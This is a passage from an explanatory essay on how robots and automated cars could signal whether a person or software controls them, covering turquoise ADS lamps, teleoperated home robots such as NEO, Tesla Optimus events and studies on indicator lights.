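Chia-Ming Chang and colleagues (2022) came closer to the visitor's question about whether the robot has seen her. They fitted a golf cart with large mechanical eyes and used virtual reality to show 18 people the cart approaching. The eyes looked either at the pedestrian or away, which helped people decide whether to cross. A researcher moved the eyes by remote control, so their gaze did not depend on the cart detecting anyone. The study shows that people respond to apparent attention, so designers need to ensure that the eyes follow what the software has actually detected.

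None of these experiments asked people who was in control. The best evidence on whether people notice that somebody may be watching comes from laptop cameras. Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues (2015) switched on the camera and its usual small indicator light while people worked. Only 45% of people noticed the light when working on the computer, and 5% when working on paper in front of it. A larger symbol on the screen raised these figures to 93% and 59%. A small lamp on a robot's chest would probably do no better than the camera light, since a guest has even less reason to look at it.

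### Turquoise lamps on automated cars

SAE International's recommended practice J3134, from 2019, describes a lamp meant to show who controls a car. The lamp lights up while an automated driving system (Level 3 or above) is engaged. J3134 recommends turquoise because traffic lights, brake lights, indicators and emergency vehicles already use most of the other distinctive colours.

In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that two American states had approved turquoise lamps for use with its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Nevada allowed them on production cars from the 2026 model year, while California allowed them only on test cars, at first for two years. The company later received permission to test them in Germany. It argued that the lamps would help police see when a driver was allowed to look at a screen. An officer at the roadside has no other easy way to tell whether the driver or the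 system is in control.

The lamps have made less progress since then. In January 2026 Mercedes said that the revised S-Class would go on sale without Drive Pilot, so the Nevada approval will apply to few cars. J3134 is only a recommendation, so other carmakers can ignore it. Several Chinese manufacturers have fitted turquoise lamps that light up during Level 2 driving, when the driver must still watch the road. If both uses spread, a pedestrian who sees a turquoise lamp won't know whether the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

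Even a consistent lamp would show the pedestrian only that the software is driving, not that it has detected her or that the car will stop. It also could not show split control, as in the Key Largo crash, where the car steered while the driver set the speed. Under J3134, the lamp would correctly have stayed off in that crash because the driver was responsible for watching the road.

The approvals show that regulators were willing to allow the lamps. They do not show that other road users understand them.

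### Home robots with a remote operator

Who controls a robot is a more personal question when the robot is in someone's home. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. NEO is supposed to do some chores using a learned policy. For chores it can't do, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset controls the robot and sees through its cameras.

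When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, a person remotely controlled it in every task she saw. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, said that operators would not connect without the owner's approval, and that owners could blur people in the video and keep the robot out of certain rooms.

These protections help the owner, who knows about the session because she approved it. Her guests and children have not seen the app, so they need a signal on the robot itself. That signal should differ from the one for ordinary activity, because NEO could be folding the same shirt whether or not a person is controlling it.

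Audiences have mistaken remotely operated robots for autonomous ones. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, some of whom were impressed by how well the robots talked. Bloomberg reported that Tesla staff had remotely controlled some of what the robots did. At the event, only guests who asked found this out, including one who asked his robot directly and learned that a human was assisting it.

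In December 2025 a video from another Tesla event, in Miami, showed an Optimus knocking over water bottles, lifting both hands to its head and falling backwards. Many viewers thought that a remote operator had just taken off a headset. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because a policy trained on the movements of human operators might copy the gesture. A visible signal of who was in control could have settled the question.

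A signal with only two settings, "human" and "autonomous", would be too simple for some robots. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that workers in Colombia were guiding Kiwibot's delivery robots around Berkeley, California. The workers sent instructions every few seconds, and the robots did some of the driving themselves. Waymo's kind of remote assistance involves even less human control. A pedestrian probably doesn't need all these distinctions, but she may want to know whether a person can see her now and whether that person can stop the robot.

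People may also watch a robot's recordings later. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up in online groups of workers hired to label them. Nobody was steering the vacuums remotely, so a lamp indicating remote control would have stayed off. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the machines had stickers about video recording and that the users had agreed to share data, but a visitor could not learn from such a sticker who would see the pictures.

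The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It has no equivalent rule for people who believe a robot is controlled by AI when a person is controlling it, although data protection law may require some notice about the robot's camera.

### Reasons not to mark the machine

Some manufacturers have worried that people would take advantage of a machine marked as self-driving. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave the self-driving cars in a London trial unmarked so that other drivers would not be tempted to bully them. A later field test by Shubham Soni and colleagues (2022) suggests that the worry was reasonable. When 18 people drove near a car they believed was automated, they accepted smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car and left less room after overtaking it.

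This is a good reason for caution about lamps on cars, where a small gap can cause a crash. It applies less to a hospital robot, which loses only a few seconds when somebody steps in front of it. Leaving a machine unmarked also works only if people can't recognise it by other means, and a driverless taxi covered in sensors is easy to recognise.

Bystanders may distrust a robot once they learn from the signal that a stranger can see through its cameras. Some will leave the room or ask the owner to end the session. The signal gives them that choice, so their reactions are a poor argument against it, even if it reduces sales.

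People have to learn what coloured lights mean before the lights can show them who controls a robot. Ford designed three patterns of white light to show that an automated car was driving itself, giving way or about to move off. Its researchers reported that people in virtual reality needed about two exposures to learn one pattern, and five to ten to learn all three. A visitor who passes a hospital robot once won't see its lights that often. The words "remote operator" on a screen need no such learning, but some people can't see them or don't read the language, so the robot should also be able to say them aloud.

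The signal can also be wrong. Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway showed in 2013 that they could reprogram the camera in some older MacBooks to record with its indicator light off. If a robot's software controls the lamp separately from the remote connection, a bug or an intruder could leave the lamp dark while somebody is steering. A safer design would use the same circuit to power the lamp and admit remote commands, so that the robot could not accept those commands with the lamp switched off. A burnt-out bulb would still be a problem, but a smaller one if autonomous operation had its own light, because people could then treat a robot with neither light on as faulty.

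Tests outside the laboratory have mostly measured how people treat a machine they believe is automated. In Ford's road trial in Virginia, a person disguised as a car seat drove the vehicle while its lights indicated automation. Researchers often hide the operator because this lets them study reactions to a machine that does not exist yet.

Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would let a robot into a locked Harvard dormitory. A researcher secretly steered the small robot, which asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot appeared to be delivering food, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in. Whoever was steering could then look around inside the building. The robot never disclosed that it had an operator, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would have stopped people from letting it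 in. Repeating the experiment with a clear "remote operator" sign on the robot in half the trials would be an inexpensive way to test this.
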